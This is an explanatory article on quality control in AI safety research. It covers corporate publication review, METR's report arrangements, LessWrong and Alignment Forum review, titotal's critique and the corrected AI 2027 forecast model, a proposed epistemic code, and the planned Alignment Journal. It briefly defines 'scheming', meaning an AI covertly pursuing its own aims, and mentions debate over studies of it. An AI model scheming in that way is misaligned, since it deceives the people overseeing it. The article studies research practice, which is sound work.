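# Who checks AI safety research: review inside the field and pressure from outside

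## How AI safety research is published and who reads it first

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems go wrong and how to keep them from doing harm. A large part of it, called alignment, is about getting capable systems to behave in line with human values and intentions. The work includes experiments on language models, tests of whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, and arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. Companies cite this research when they declare a model fit for release, and governments can draw on it when they write rules, so a mistake may matter well outside the laboratory.

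Few people do AI safety research. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, counted 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles and company websites to get the figure, which the first three companies called too low without giving another. Other safety researchers work at non-profits, universities and government institutes. Even if the true total is several times larger, authors and readers will often know each other, and many authors are paid by the company whose systems they study. These ties raise the question of who checks the work and whether the checker has any hold over an author who got it wrong. External accountability means that people who did not produce the research press for errors to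 be corrected and can impose consequences if it is wrong.

### Four routes into print

When a researcher at an AI company finishes a paper, the first readers with power over it are other employees, many of whom are not researchers. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a December 2025 article in the online AI publication Transformer, a former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said most of the feedback from outside the research team concerned optics rather than rigour or merit. The review also affected which topics people chose, since those who expected a refusal saw little point in starting.

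He is only one anonymous source, but Miles Brundage made a milder version of the same complaint under his own name in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* in October 2024. Brundage had helped write several iterations of OpenAI's publication policies. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, but he left partly because OpenAI's had become too much for him. Similar complaints have been made about economic research. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had grown hesitant to publish on the economic harms of AI, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope.

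Google has done this for longer. By late 2020 it had introduced a "sensitive topics" review for its researchers' papers. ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* reports that, after staff revolted over the ousting of two prominent researchers, executives promised a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Google DeepMind then tightened its rules for commercial reasons. The Financial Times spoke to seven current and former scientists there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The newspaper's article, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and says researchers had to convince several staff members that a paper was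 worth publishing. Such internal reviewers can ask for changes, delay a paper, or stop it.

The company that develops a new model also decides when to publish its safety report and how long to make it. Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model to the public as a "preview". British lawmakers wrote to complain that the card lacked substantive detail about external evaluations, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The lawmakers could cite a commitment Google had made at an international summit, but they had no power to compel a fuller report.

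Non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research choose their own topics and do not report to a product team. But they need models to study, and a company that grants early access to one can ask to read the results first. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, opened its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note on independence. It disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. In exchange, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text the model produces as it works towards an answer. METR's evaluation of the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max opened with the same note.

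The redactions from one such review are on record. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed what was removed from its GPT-5 report in a forum comment: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public post that did not claim to be formal oversight. He may well be right that the conclusions and tone were unaffected, but readers can't check this because they can't see what METR removed.

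The third route has no such gatekeeper. An independent author can post a preprint, a paper released before peer review, on the repository arXiv, or write for LessWrong, a discussion forum where many alignment researchers gather, without a referee approving the findings first. (LessWrong's offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, restricts membership.) Any checking happens after publication, through community review, in which a forum's readers or members of the same field assess the work through comments, votes or invited reviews. Commenters can demand any change, but they can enforce it only through the author's reputation.

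Conferences and journals choose other researchers to review a paper before accepting it. These peer reviewers can ask for new experiments or recommend rejection. Plenty of safety research goes through this process. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, from a search that closed in November 2023. They found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data rather than rogue superintelligence. They also wrote that safety research often appears first on preprint servers, and that their review didn't cover forum discussions. People who read only the peer-reviewed literature could therefore have a rather different idea of the field from people who read only LessWrong.

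The same paper may go through a company's legal review, appear as a preprint, receive comments on forums and reach a conference months later. Adam Gleave of the non-profit FAR.AI told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by then.

### Why the field built its own channels

Part of the explanation is that universities did not want the work. Until recently, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

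Computer science departments can no longer afford to train frontier models. Training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. Krueger said many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best systems, though some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

Speed also influenced how researchers published. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years will not want to spend time writing.

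These reasons are respectable, but the ones Krueger collected in a 2023 LessWrong post are less flattering. Researchers outside academia told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy to write them and nobody wanted to. None of these is an argument that the work is checked better elsewhere.

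The article first criticizes the arrangement for its close financial and social ties. Coefficient Giving, a large funder with ties to the effective altruism movement, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Staff move between funders, evaluators and companies, and many share offices, houses and social lives in Berkeley, San Francisco and London. Sources told Transformer that people generally handle these ties in good faith. The worry is that groupthink will lead everyone to work from the same few ideas.

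Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts compute, is the article's main example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. Other researchers have compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when people who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what they saw. These critics want stricter evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

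Some readers disputed the Transformer article in the replies beneath it. One wrote that most scholars of MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, do publish at main conferences, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tried to attract academics with a £15 million grant round that could fund only half the projects it wanted. Another thought the critique was a few years out of date and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. The MATS claim came without figures. The article draws on good witnesses to how the field works, but neither side had counted mistakes.

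### What "quality control" can mean

Some of this disagreement comes from treating three jobs of review as one. The first is catching errors, such as a bug in the code or a conclusion that does not follow. The second is ranking importance, so that busy people know which of a thousand papers to read. The third is certifying work, so that outsiders such as ministers or journalists have grounds to rely on research they cannot judge themselves.

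Research can be ranked, certified and checked for errors, and a single institution may do one of these jobs well and another badly. Forum votes and Twitter likes rank research. Conference acceptance certifies it and, to a small extent, ranks it. A hostile reader with the data catches errors, but may certify nothing if he is unknown outside the field. *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is mostly about certification. It argues that only those who "play ball" can persuade the world. Transformer's point about groupthink concerns ranking, while its point about the field giving up academia's inherited legitimacy concerns certification. The communications review that the former OpenAI employee described protects the company and does none of the three jobs. In a second remark in the article, a former OpenAI researcher said that the bar is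 much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides, which makes the review a poor way to catch errors.

Reproducibility and replication are different tests of a result. Suppose a company reports that a new training method halves the share of harmful answers. The result is reproducible if another laboratory runs the company's code on the company's data and gets the same halving. It is replicated if a new team tries the method on a different model with new questions and harmful answers fall again. A reproducible result can fail to replicate, for instance because the original questions happened to suit the method. An outsider without the code, the data or the model may be unable to attempt either test.

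A conflict of interest is a stake in the outcome, such as pay, employment or reputation, that could bias an author or a reviewer. Transformer's article is an example. The publication disclosed that its primary funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field being criticized. This conflict does not prove bias, but it gives readers a reason to seek a second opinion from someone without the same stake.

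### How often does anyone else check?

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University tried to quantify how this research is checked. He registered a plan to sample at least thirty alignment papers and have two people code each one. So far he has reported a pilot, in which he alone coded ten papers for five markers. Four of the papers concern reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings steer a model's training. Three concern safety evaluation and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Two are on mechanistic interpretability and one is on robustness.

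| Marker | Papers out of ten | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0 | 0–27.8% |
| Stated limitations or residual risk | 9 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 1.8–40.4% |

None of the ten papers cites an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim. Navaie considers this his strongest result and argues that the practice cannot be common, given an upper bound of 27.8%.

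That conclusion is about as strong as ten papers can support, and may be too strong. Navaie used the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions in small samples. If none of *n* papers has an independent check, the interval's upper end is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, so ten papers give 3.84/13.84, or 27.8%. If one alignment paper in five had an independent check, a random sample of ten would still miss them all about 11% of the time. If Navaie overlooked a single case, the interval should be 1.8% to 40.4%, and with one coder we can't tell how likely that is. Thirty papers without a single check would lower the upper end to about 11%.

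The marker is evidence of what checks authors arrange before they publish. It misses later checks, such as a replication that another team publishes a year afterwards, so a zero is compatible with a fair amount of later checking. The 40% for worst-case testing mostly reflects the mix of papers. All four positives come from the red-teaming and robustness groups, where attacking the system is the topic, and none come from the other six papers. Navaie calls the figures indicative and makes no claim for the whole field.

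In a separate audit, he scored eight influential papers 0, 1 or 2 on each of eight principles. The papers included the *GPT-4 Technical Report* and those behind InstructGPT and Constitutional AI, two methods of training models to behave as intended. A second coder scored three of the papers and agreed with him on 83% of the 24 scores. Weighted kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.79. The sample was not random, and Navaie offers the audit only as a sign that people can apply the rubric.

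Scores for full reporting and structured accounting of uncertainty averaged zero in every group. This is consistent with nine of ten pilot papers stating their limitations, since a paragraph of caveats requires much less than a register of assumptions and failure modes. For independent verification, the paper's text describes the scores as near zero across all groups, but its table gives averages of 0.75 for RLHF, 0 for red-teaming, and 1 for each of the other two. Most of the gap is probably because strong internal checking with no independent check on record scores a 1 under the codebook, but "near zero" is still the wrong description of those averages.

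From all this Navaie builds a proposed code, the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA). Its eight principles ask authors to:

- release their materials;
- report failures and conflicts of interest;
- keep claims in proportion to evidence;
- get at least one independent and hostile replication of any major safety claim;
- maintain their data and code;
- publish red-team critiques;
- keep a register of what they do not know;
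- separate conjecture from fact.

In the scoring rubric, the last principle becomes a duty to explain how decision-makers should use the result. The requirements increase with the stakes. Exploratory work need only label its conjectures, keep a light uncertainty register and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim used to justify deployment must meet all eight principles.

The obvious objection to disclosure is that some material could help an attacker and some is commercially valuable. The code therefore allows four levels of disclosure: public release, public release with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee with named members would have to sign each restriction and log it publicly. To stop authors from treating the code as a formality, it also requires random spot checks, outside verification of important claims chosen by lottery, and disclosure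 of any access to models or computing power that a replicator would lack.

Navaie concedes that a company adopting the code alone would take on burdens its rivals escape. He looks instead to conferences, which could make the checks a condition of acceptance, to regulators, and to funders, who he suggests might set aside 5 to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Nobody has yet tested whether papers that score well on the rubric hold up better afterwards. His plan calls for a later comparison of matched papers and a trial with a venue, funder or laboratory. Until those are done, he describes the code as a proposal rather than a validated intervention.

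## The Alignment Forum and LessWrong: review by readers

The AI Alignment Forum runs on the same software as LessWrong and shows a subset of its posts. Anyone can open a LessWrong account and write a post. Readers vote it up or down, and the score helps determine how many people see it. Users with more karma, the running total of votes on their past writing, have stronger votes. People whose earlier writing was well received therefore have more say over what others read.

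Only members can post directly to the Alignment Forum. Everyone else posts to LessWrong, and a member or a moderator may then promote the post. Moderators have said that somebody usually looks at a post within a day, and that an author who hears nothing can message them for an answer.

Membership is hard to get. One researcher who had written safety papers complained publicly that nobody was processing applications, and that getting a paper into an AI conference had been easier than getting a post onto the forum. A moderator replied that the team had never planned to respond to the application form, and that it almost never invited anyone without a long record of alignment work it thought good. He compared members to a conference's reviewers rather than its authors. The team had considered this researcher and decided against an invitation, though the moderator admitted to a possible blind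 spot about research on the inner workings of neural networks. He also would not promise to explain why the team passed over a post, because giving feedback on everything would take two or three full-time staff.

Promotion means that a member or moderator found a post relevant and good enough. Nobody has to check a proof or rerun any code first. Any such checking happens in the comments, where a reader can dispute a step in the argument and others can vote on the objection. The author can correct the post, argue back, or say nothing.

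### The yearly Review

LessWrong also re-examines older posts in its Annual Review, which it describes as "kind of like our site's peer review process". In December and January, readers return to posts from the previous year, after the hype has faded and flaws have had time to surface. Members nominate posts, readers review them, and a vote produces a ranking. The Review of 2024's posts opened on 1 December 2025, when posts from January 2024 were almost two years old.

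That delay makes sense for judging whether an idea lasted, but it is too long for catching a bug in a forecast that people are already using. The final vote also compares posts that have little in common. One participant worried that AI posts would fill the top places simply because the readership had shifted towards AI, and asked for separate results.

The Review's organisers tried to make it especially useful to the alignment field, because many researchers had told them they wanted more review. One year they let people nominate work published outside LessWrong, though one organiser admitted that they had barely advertised this. They also urged senior researchers to write reviews. One person they had cited as a supporter replied that his view was mixed. He usually wanted reviews to engage with the details of the work, but he expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a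 line of work was worth doing. He wrote that commenters on the two sites were not very good at engaging with details and typically did not know machine learning well enough to judge the details of its papers.

He had himself posted several technical reviews as ordinary comments over about six months, and he gave other authors feedback in private. Making the private feedback public would take perhaps ten times the work, because he would have to write for strangers and meet a higher standard. When someone pointed out that reviewers need only make different mistakes from the author, not fewer, he agreed but still predicted that they would miss the errors. The organiser found this self-defeating, seeing no one else to review weak work if the people who complain about it won't.

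In an earlier discussion about reviewing alignment work from 2018, a researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley counted two people from his own centre who really took part in the Alignment Forum, one from OpenAI's safety team of more than ten, and one from DeepMind. The forum's regulars and the researchers at companies and universities disagreed about what good work looked like, so he expected each side's ratings of the other's work to be close to worthless. He thought newcomers would believe the ratings anyway, because a "review" with a ranking carries more authority than one person's comment. Another participant found this too gloomy and saw no harm in forum members telling each other that they thought a DeepMind paper was valuable.

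### One correction, from start to finish

The forums do sometimes produce very detailed criticism. The best example is the criticism of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, and almost a million people visited its web page within a few weeks. The project said hundreds of people had reviewed the text beforehand, some of them only in part.

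A forecasting model of roughly 300 lines of code accompanied the story. It estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods used METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The method extended the trend in these horizons to the length the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need, which Eli Lifland put at ten years of human work and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic at six weeks.

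titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, took the code apart. titotal is the username of a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI and had at first been content to wait for the forecast to fail. The work kept spreading, so he read the model in his spare time and posted the result on 19 June. Lifland checked a draft for factual errors.

His main target was the curve. The forecasters gave somewhat over 40% of their probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

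4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. *Infinitely many* doublings fit into less than four years. With a starting horizon of 15 minutes, the horizon after *t* months is

15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58).

That gives about 10,000 hours after three years and about two million years after 44 months. Past month 45 the formula returns complex numbers.

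The 45 months do not depend on the starting horizon, so an AI system that could manage only a nanosecond's work today would still reach an infinite horizon on the same date. titotal granted that a curve can be useful over a short range even if it becomes unrealistic later, and the model used this one only up to the superhuman-coder threshold. But he wanted a reason to prefer it to the many other curves that grow faster than exponentially, and found none. He fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's eleven data points and could hardly tell the fits apart, yet one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

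The second major fault was in how the model handled AI's help with AI research. In the model, AI tools had made research about 1.1 times as fast by 2025 and would speed it up further as they improved. titotal ran the same equation backwards and got a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that the tools of the time were slowing researchers down. The forecasters themselves estimated that those tools had helped a little.

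Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo first replied in a comment. They promised titotal $500 under a bounty scheme for useful critiques and said that his points would not significantly move their overall median. Lifland later edited the comment to say that the points plausibly would. The full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, appeared in December 2025, about six months after the critique.

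It confirmed that the backwards run had exposed a bug. The code was supposed to interpolate the *gain* from AI, meaning the multiplier minus one, between 0.1 in 2025 and 7.5 at the superhuman coder, but it interpolated the multiplier itself, between 1.1 and 8.5. Halfway along, the intended method gives √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or 1.87, while the published code gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. As a result, simulated research sped up far too early. Fixing the error delayed the median arrival of the superhuman coder by nine months.

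Peter Johnson, another critic, also received $500. After the forecasters addressed the problems they accepted from both critics, and a few smaller ones they found themselves, the median under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Only nine of the 27 months of delay come directly from a mistake that titotal found, but the repaired model gives noticeably weaker support for the year in the title.

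The forecasters accepted several smaller complaints in whole or in part:

| titotal's complaint | Forecasters' answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The curve fitted to RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, never entered the simulation | They had adjusted its result by judgement, and the write-up was unclear | Clearer wording; no RE-Bench step in the next model |
| The graph on the website did not come from the model | It showed the story's rough path, but they should have labelled it better | Revised graph and text |
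| The "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially once AI helps with research | Hard to communicate | An added qualifier |
| The starting horizon has no error range | Reasonable, but with little effect on the result | None |

titotal noticed another problem with the graph. Its doubling times fell much faster than the 15% per doubling in its caption, so he concluded that it must come from some other model. Well after his critique, the forecasters found that another coding error was the cause. They also added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, and a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year while their medians were later.

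The forecasters also corrected titotal. He had accused the write-up of leaving out a parameter, and withdrew the charge after they showed him where it was.

The curve is still in dispute. The forecasters agreed that they had defended it badly, but said they should have given superexponential growth *more* weight. They argued that because METR defines a horizon by the time people need for a task, a system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such a system is possible with a finite amount of computing, the curve has to shoot upwards at some point. They also argued that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on one long task carries over to others. titotal had already called an infinite horizon unreasonable, since a person given an absurdly long time could accomplish a great deal.

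The forecasters replied to the nanosecond objection that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. That is a fair defence of the curve's shape, but the forecast still depends on the first doubling time. Their 80% range for that was 2.5 to 9 months, which means the horizon would become infinite in 25 to 90 months. The repaired superexponential curve fits past data much better, but they admitted that this was partly luck, because they hadn't tested it before publication. In August 2026, the topics listed for AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, still included the question of when time horizons become infinite.

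The two sides also disagree about what such a model is good for, and better code wouldn't settle that disagreement. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on it. The forecasters answered that people have to make decisions like whether to go to law school anyway, and that using a flawed model with intuition is better than using intuition alone.

### What happens to everyone else

titotal examined the model because it was famous. Other readers had a look and got less far. The author of *The practical value of flawed models* had run the simulation and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but hadn't seen how strange the curve was and had missed several of the other faults. An obscure forecast with the same bug would probably have kept it, since finding it took someone willing to run the equation backwards and publish a very long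 article about the result.

Critics also compete for attention. In *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, Davies argued that the same forecast cited reports that did not support its predictions. The post had four comments and a score of 18 on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared with a score of 286 for titotal's post. One commenter wrote that titotal's criticisms seemed much more concerning, which may well be right. But bad citations are errors too, and Davies' charge got far less scrutiny.

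There seems to be no published count of how many posts receive detailed criticism. Lists of recent LessWrong posts on three unrelated pages, *GiveCalc* (2025), *Energy and Ingenuity* (2025) and *Speciesquest 2026*, give rough comment numbers for 24 posts from December 2025. Nine had no comments, and three attracted 71 of the 116 comments. A small study of what makes language models quit conversations, posted on New Year's Eve, had none. The AI Futures Project's new timelines model, posted about an hour later, had 34. The sample is tiny, many of the posts are not research, comments can arrive later, and many don't involve any checking. Still, a small study with no comments has had no public review.

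### Forum review against academic review

The forum reviewed *AI 2027* quickly. Researchers who discuss review times consider four months good for a peer-reviewed venue. At that pace, a paper submitted in April 2025 would have got its reviews in August, two months after titotal published his. An editor probably wouldn't have picked him as a referee, because he works in another field, but on the forum he needed only the public code and a free account. The argument remains online, including both sides' mistakes and retractions, whereas journals usually don't publish referee reports. Still, hundreds of people read drafts of *AI 2027* before the bug was found, so two more readers chosen by a journal might have missed it too.

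Public criticism has social consequences for the critic, though. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thanked titotal for the substance but objected to the word "bad" in titotal's title. He also thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. The rebuke was mild, and titotal, a physicist writing under a username, could shrug it off. Someone who hopes to work for a paper's author, or to get a grant from the author's funder, may prefer to keep quiet, which is partly why anonymous peer review exists.

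People inside a field have more trouble seeing the assumptions they share. In a discussion of whether the field needed a journal, one researcher doubted a claim he had heard, that alignment researchers already sent their drafts to plenty of peers and so there was nothing to fix. His reason was that criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to get and takes effort to use. Votes can make this worse, since readers who can't check an argument can still upvote it for its conclusion. The high score on titotal's critique shows that forum readers will sometimes reward an attack on a popular work, but it gives less reassurance about posts that nobody has attacked.

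A PhD student in AI safety argued for academic peer review on the Effective Altruism Forum. Commenters can't stop publication, he wrote, so authors take them less seriously, and when a dispute runs six replies deep, the post stands and nobody reads the dispute. He cited his own experience. In a paper at a leading AI theory conference, he had proved that a certain kind of agent would not aim to kill everyone, and the Alignment Forum post about it got 22 upvotes and one comment. The most popular reply to his argument disputed parts of this account. He also pointed out that nearly every academic discipline has adopted peer review, but that is little evidence about error rates. At four leading economics journals, the papers that referees liked best did go on to collect more citations, which shows that referees can rank papers, but a much-cited paper can still be wrong.

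His point about authority is stronger. The AI Futures Project chose to answer titotal in detail, and it had already offered money for criticism. Forum critics also called most of the public research from Conjecture, an alignment company, low-quality and recommended internal peer review. According to a philosopher who follows these debates, the company called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to engage with the substance in detail. No editor could require it to reply. A new journal for alignment research pays reviewers and lets editors require replies. Paid public evaluation also provides scrutiny, but the evaluators can't reject a paper.

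## The Alignment Journal: paid review run by the field

The Alignment Journal is a new academic journal for research on designing a superintelligent AI that shares human values. Its organisers want to combine the speed of an internet forum with the careful reading and formal standing of a good journal. Around the start of September 2026 they began inviting selected papers, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It is unclear whether they kept to that date. The journal had not published a paper when the invitations went out, so most of its rules are still plans, though the organisers tried a few at a conference in 2025.

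### Earlier proposals

People in the field had discussed such a journal for years. *Idea: Open Access AI Safety Journal*, a short forum post written before 2021, drew an objection that came up again later. One commenter warned that a journal nobody respected could do harm, because AI researchers might come to see safety as the "fringe field" that published there. He also opposed a low-effort first attempt, because people who had seen one journal fail would be less willing to help with a better one. Another reader suggested leaving the papers on arXiv and adding only the review, an arrangement known as an overlay journal. The papers would then remain available even if the journal closed.

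*The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021) made a more detailed proposal. The journal would have an editor from each big laboratory, plus perhaps some independent researchers, and would publish signed reviews next to the papers. Its author thought anonymity was hopeless in such a small field because reviewers and authors could usually guess each other's names. He conceded that people might be too polite to reject a friend's bad paper, but trusted the community to point out problems anyway.

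Several commenters opposed a separate journal. One had heard safety researchers say that papers in the existing journal on artificial general intelligence were probably not worth reading. Another expected it to cut the field off further from mainstream AI and do little for academic careers. A third found the idea paradoxical, since researchers who worry about extinction often choose topics because academia neglects them, and tend to move on once a topic becomes respectable.

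One sceptic said four things would all have to be true to change his mind. Safety researchers would have to publish three to ten times as many papers a year as the field of causal inference. About three tenured professors at top-ten universities who were committed to alignment, and three well-cited professors who were mostly sympathetic, would have to want to edit the journal. More than 20 great papers a year would have to be failing to get into the top AI journals, and he guessed the number was about two. The chance of someone else founding a worse journal within three years would have to be above 20%.

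The condition about professors now looks closest to being met, since the senior editors include academics at MIT, Stanford and University College London. The number of good papers without a suitable venue is harder to judge. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) wrote in *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon* that researchers commonly report a shortage of venues for foundational work, but they gave no count.

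### From preprint to decision

Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency, are the journal's managing editors. They and their colleagues published tentative rules for the journal in *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies* in April 2026.

A submission starts as a public preprint with the authors' names on it, so the journal can't keep a bad paper off the internet, and its reviewers know whose work they are reading. An editor first decides whether the paper deserves review. If it does, a senior editor usually recruits an "action editor" to find reviewers and run the discussion.

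The paper's title then goes on a public list, and any researcher can volunteer to review the paper or nominate someone else. The Alignment Journal would judge volunteers on their expertise, like any other candidate. Authors may suggest reviewers too, but editors will typically invite at most one of them. The public list would give an outsider like titotal, who criticised the *AI 2027* forecast in detail in his spare time, a way to become a reviewer. It would also attract an author's friends and rivals, though the organisers expect the resulting bias to be no worse than that of reviewers whom authors suggest.

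They had already seen the effects of poor matching at the first ILIAD conference, an alignment meeting of about 120 people in 2024, where the organisers gave each submitting author two papers to review at random. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and nine workshop papers took more than eight months to come out. The new journal's eventual target is about one month from submission to publication.

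During review, authors don't know who the reviewers are, and the discussion stays private. The organisers hope this will encourage honesty and protect junior reviewers from reprisals. They admit that an anonymous reviewer could unfairly get a good paper rejected. If the editors reject a paper, its authors may therefore publish the discussion without the reviewers' names, and reviewers may post their own comments elsewhere. The editors publish reviewers' names by default when they accept a paper. The full senior board hears appeals.

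The list of papers under review is public, so readers can also work out which ones were never published. This makes rejection somewhat embarrassing, although a missing paper could equally have been withdrawn by its authors.

### The reviewer abstract

The Alignment Journal plans to print a second abstract beside the authors' own, in which a reviewer describes the paper's contribution, its weaknesses and the readers it would suit. Most journals reduce months of reviewers' work to a decision to accept or reject. The organisers tested reviewer-written abstracts at ODYSSEY, the second ILIAD conference, in August 2025, and the Alignment Journal has reprinted three of the results.

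An anonymous reviewer called a theorem by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson about very wide neural networks "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. Daniel Herrmann warned readers of Abram Demski's paper on decision theory that its theorems rely on strong assumptions and that the proofs may seem anticlimactic. In his review of Aryeh Brill's mathematical model of how general abilities emerge in larger AI systems, Rif Saurous wrote that it was still unclear what parameter values would be reasonable.

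An outsider learns much more from such a text than from the word "accepted". But none of the three reviewers says whether they checked the proofs, which is what a reader who can't check them would most want to know. The organisers also chose these examples to show the format's value, so the average text may be less informative.

Authors don't have to agree with the reviewer abstract, but if they can't get its wording changed, they can withdraw the paper, and then neither is published. The organisers would regret this and want editors to work hard for a compromise first. Rejected papers get no reviewer abstract. The harshest assessments may therefore never appear, so readers can't infer from mild published abstracts that reviewers found only mild faults.

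At ODYSSEY, authors and reviewers argued very little over the texts. The reviewers may have been fair, or they may have softened their criticism in advance. Their instructions did ask them to avoid any overall verdict and to describe a deficiency instead of calling something weak. I suspect that specialists can easily tell from such a description how serious a fault is, but that ministers and journalists can't.

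It is also unclear what happens when someone finds an error after publication. The organisers' 2025 sketch of a journal included a new review for papers found to have problems. In September 2026 they described the published article as permanent and unchanging, and did not mention repeat reviews.

### What reviewers would earn

The organisers expect to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000 for a paper. In the schedule they offered as a starting point, the base fee is $100 plus $20 a page, without appendices. An "excellent" review doubles the base fee. Reviewers get another $100 for each week they beat a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. A 20-page paper would pay as follows:

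| Part of the fee | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base: $100 + 20 × $20 | $500 | $500 |
| Doubling for quality | – | $500 |
| Speed | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | – | $300 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$1,500** |

On a paper of this length, an excellent review earns the same bonus as finishing five weeks early, which is longer than the whole deadline, so a reviewer has little reason to rush. On a five-page paper, the base fee is only $200, and finishing two weeks early pays as much as writing an excellent review. Only accepted papers get a reviewer abstract, so a reviewer who recommends rejection reduces his own chance of earning the $300 abstract bonus. The sum is small, but the organisers could remove the problem by paying for a written summary of every paper.

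They consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. At $3,000 each, 25 papers would cost $75,000 and a thousand would cost $3 million, so the scheme suits a small journal much better than a large conference.

At ODYSSEY the rates were lower: $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and $100 more for the abstract. The organisers estimated the cost at about $850 a paper, based on two and a half reviews at an average of $300 each, plus one abstract. That average assumes that about half the reviews were excellent, or that the other amounts balance out the same way. As of April 2026 the organisers had not yet issued the payments or asked reviewers what they thought of them, so the trial shows what such a scheme might cost but little about whether it works. The first reports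 arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference, and the organisers could not tell how much of this was due to the money and how much to the conference deadline.

An experiment at a medical journal gives some reason to expect that paying reviewers would have modest effects. Cotton and colleagues offered reviewers $250, and according to the blog NeuroDojo (2025), the rate of completed reviews was 8% higher and reviews arrived one day earlier on average. The quality of the reviews did not noticeably change, although editors had left about a third of them ungraded. The Alignment Journal would pay more and reward quality directly, which could work better than the medical journal's flat fee if editors can recognise an excellent review.

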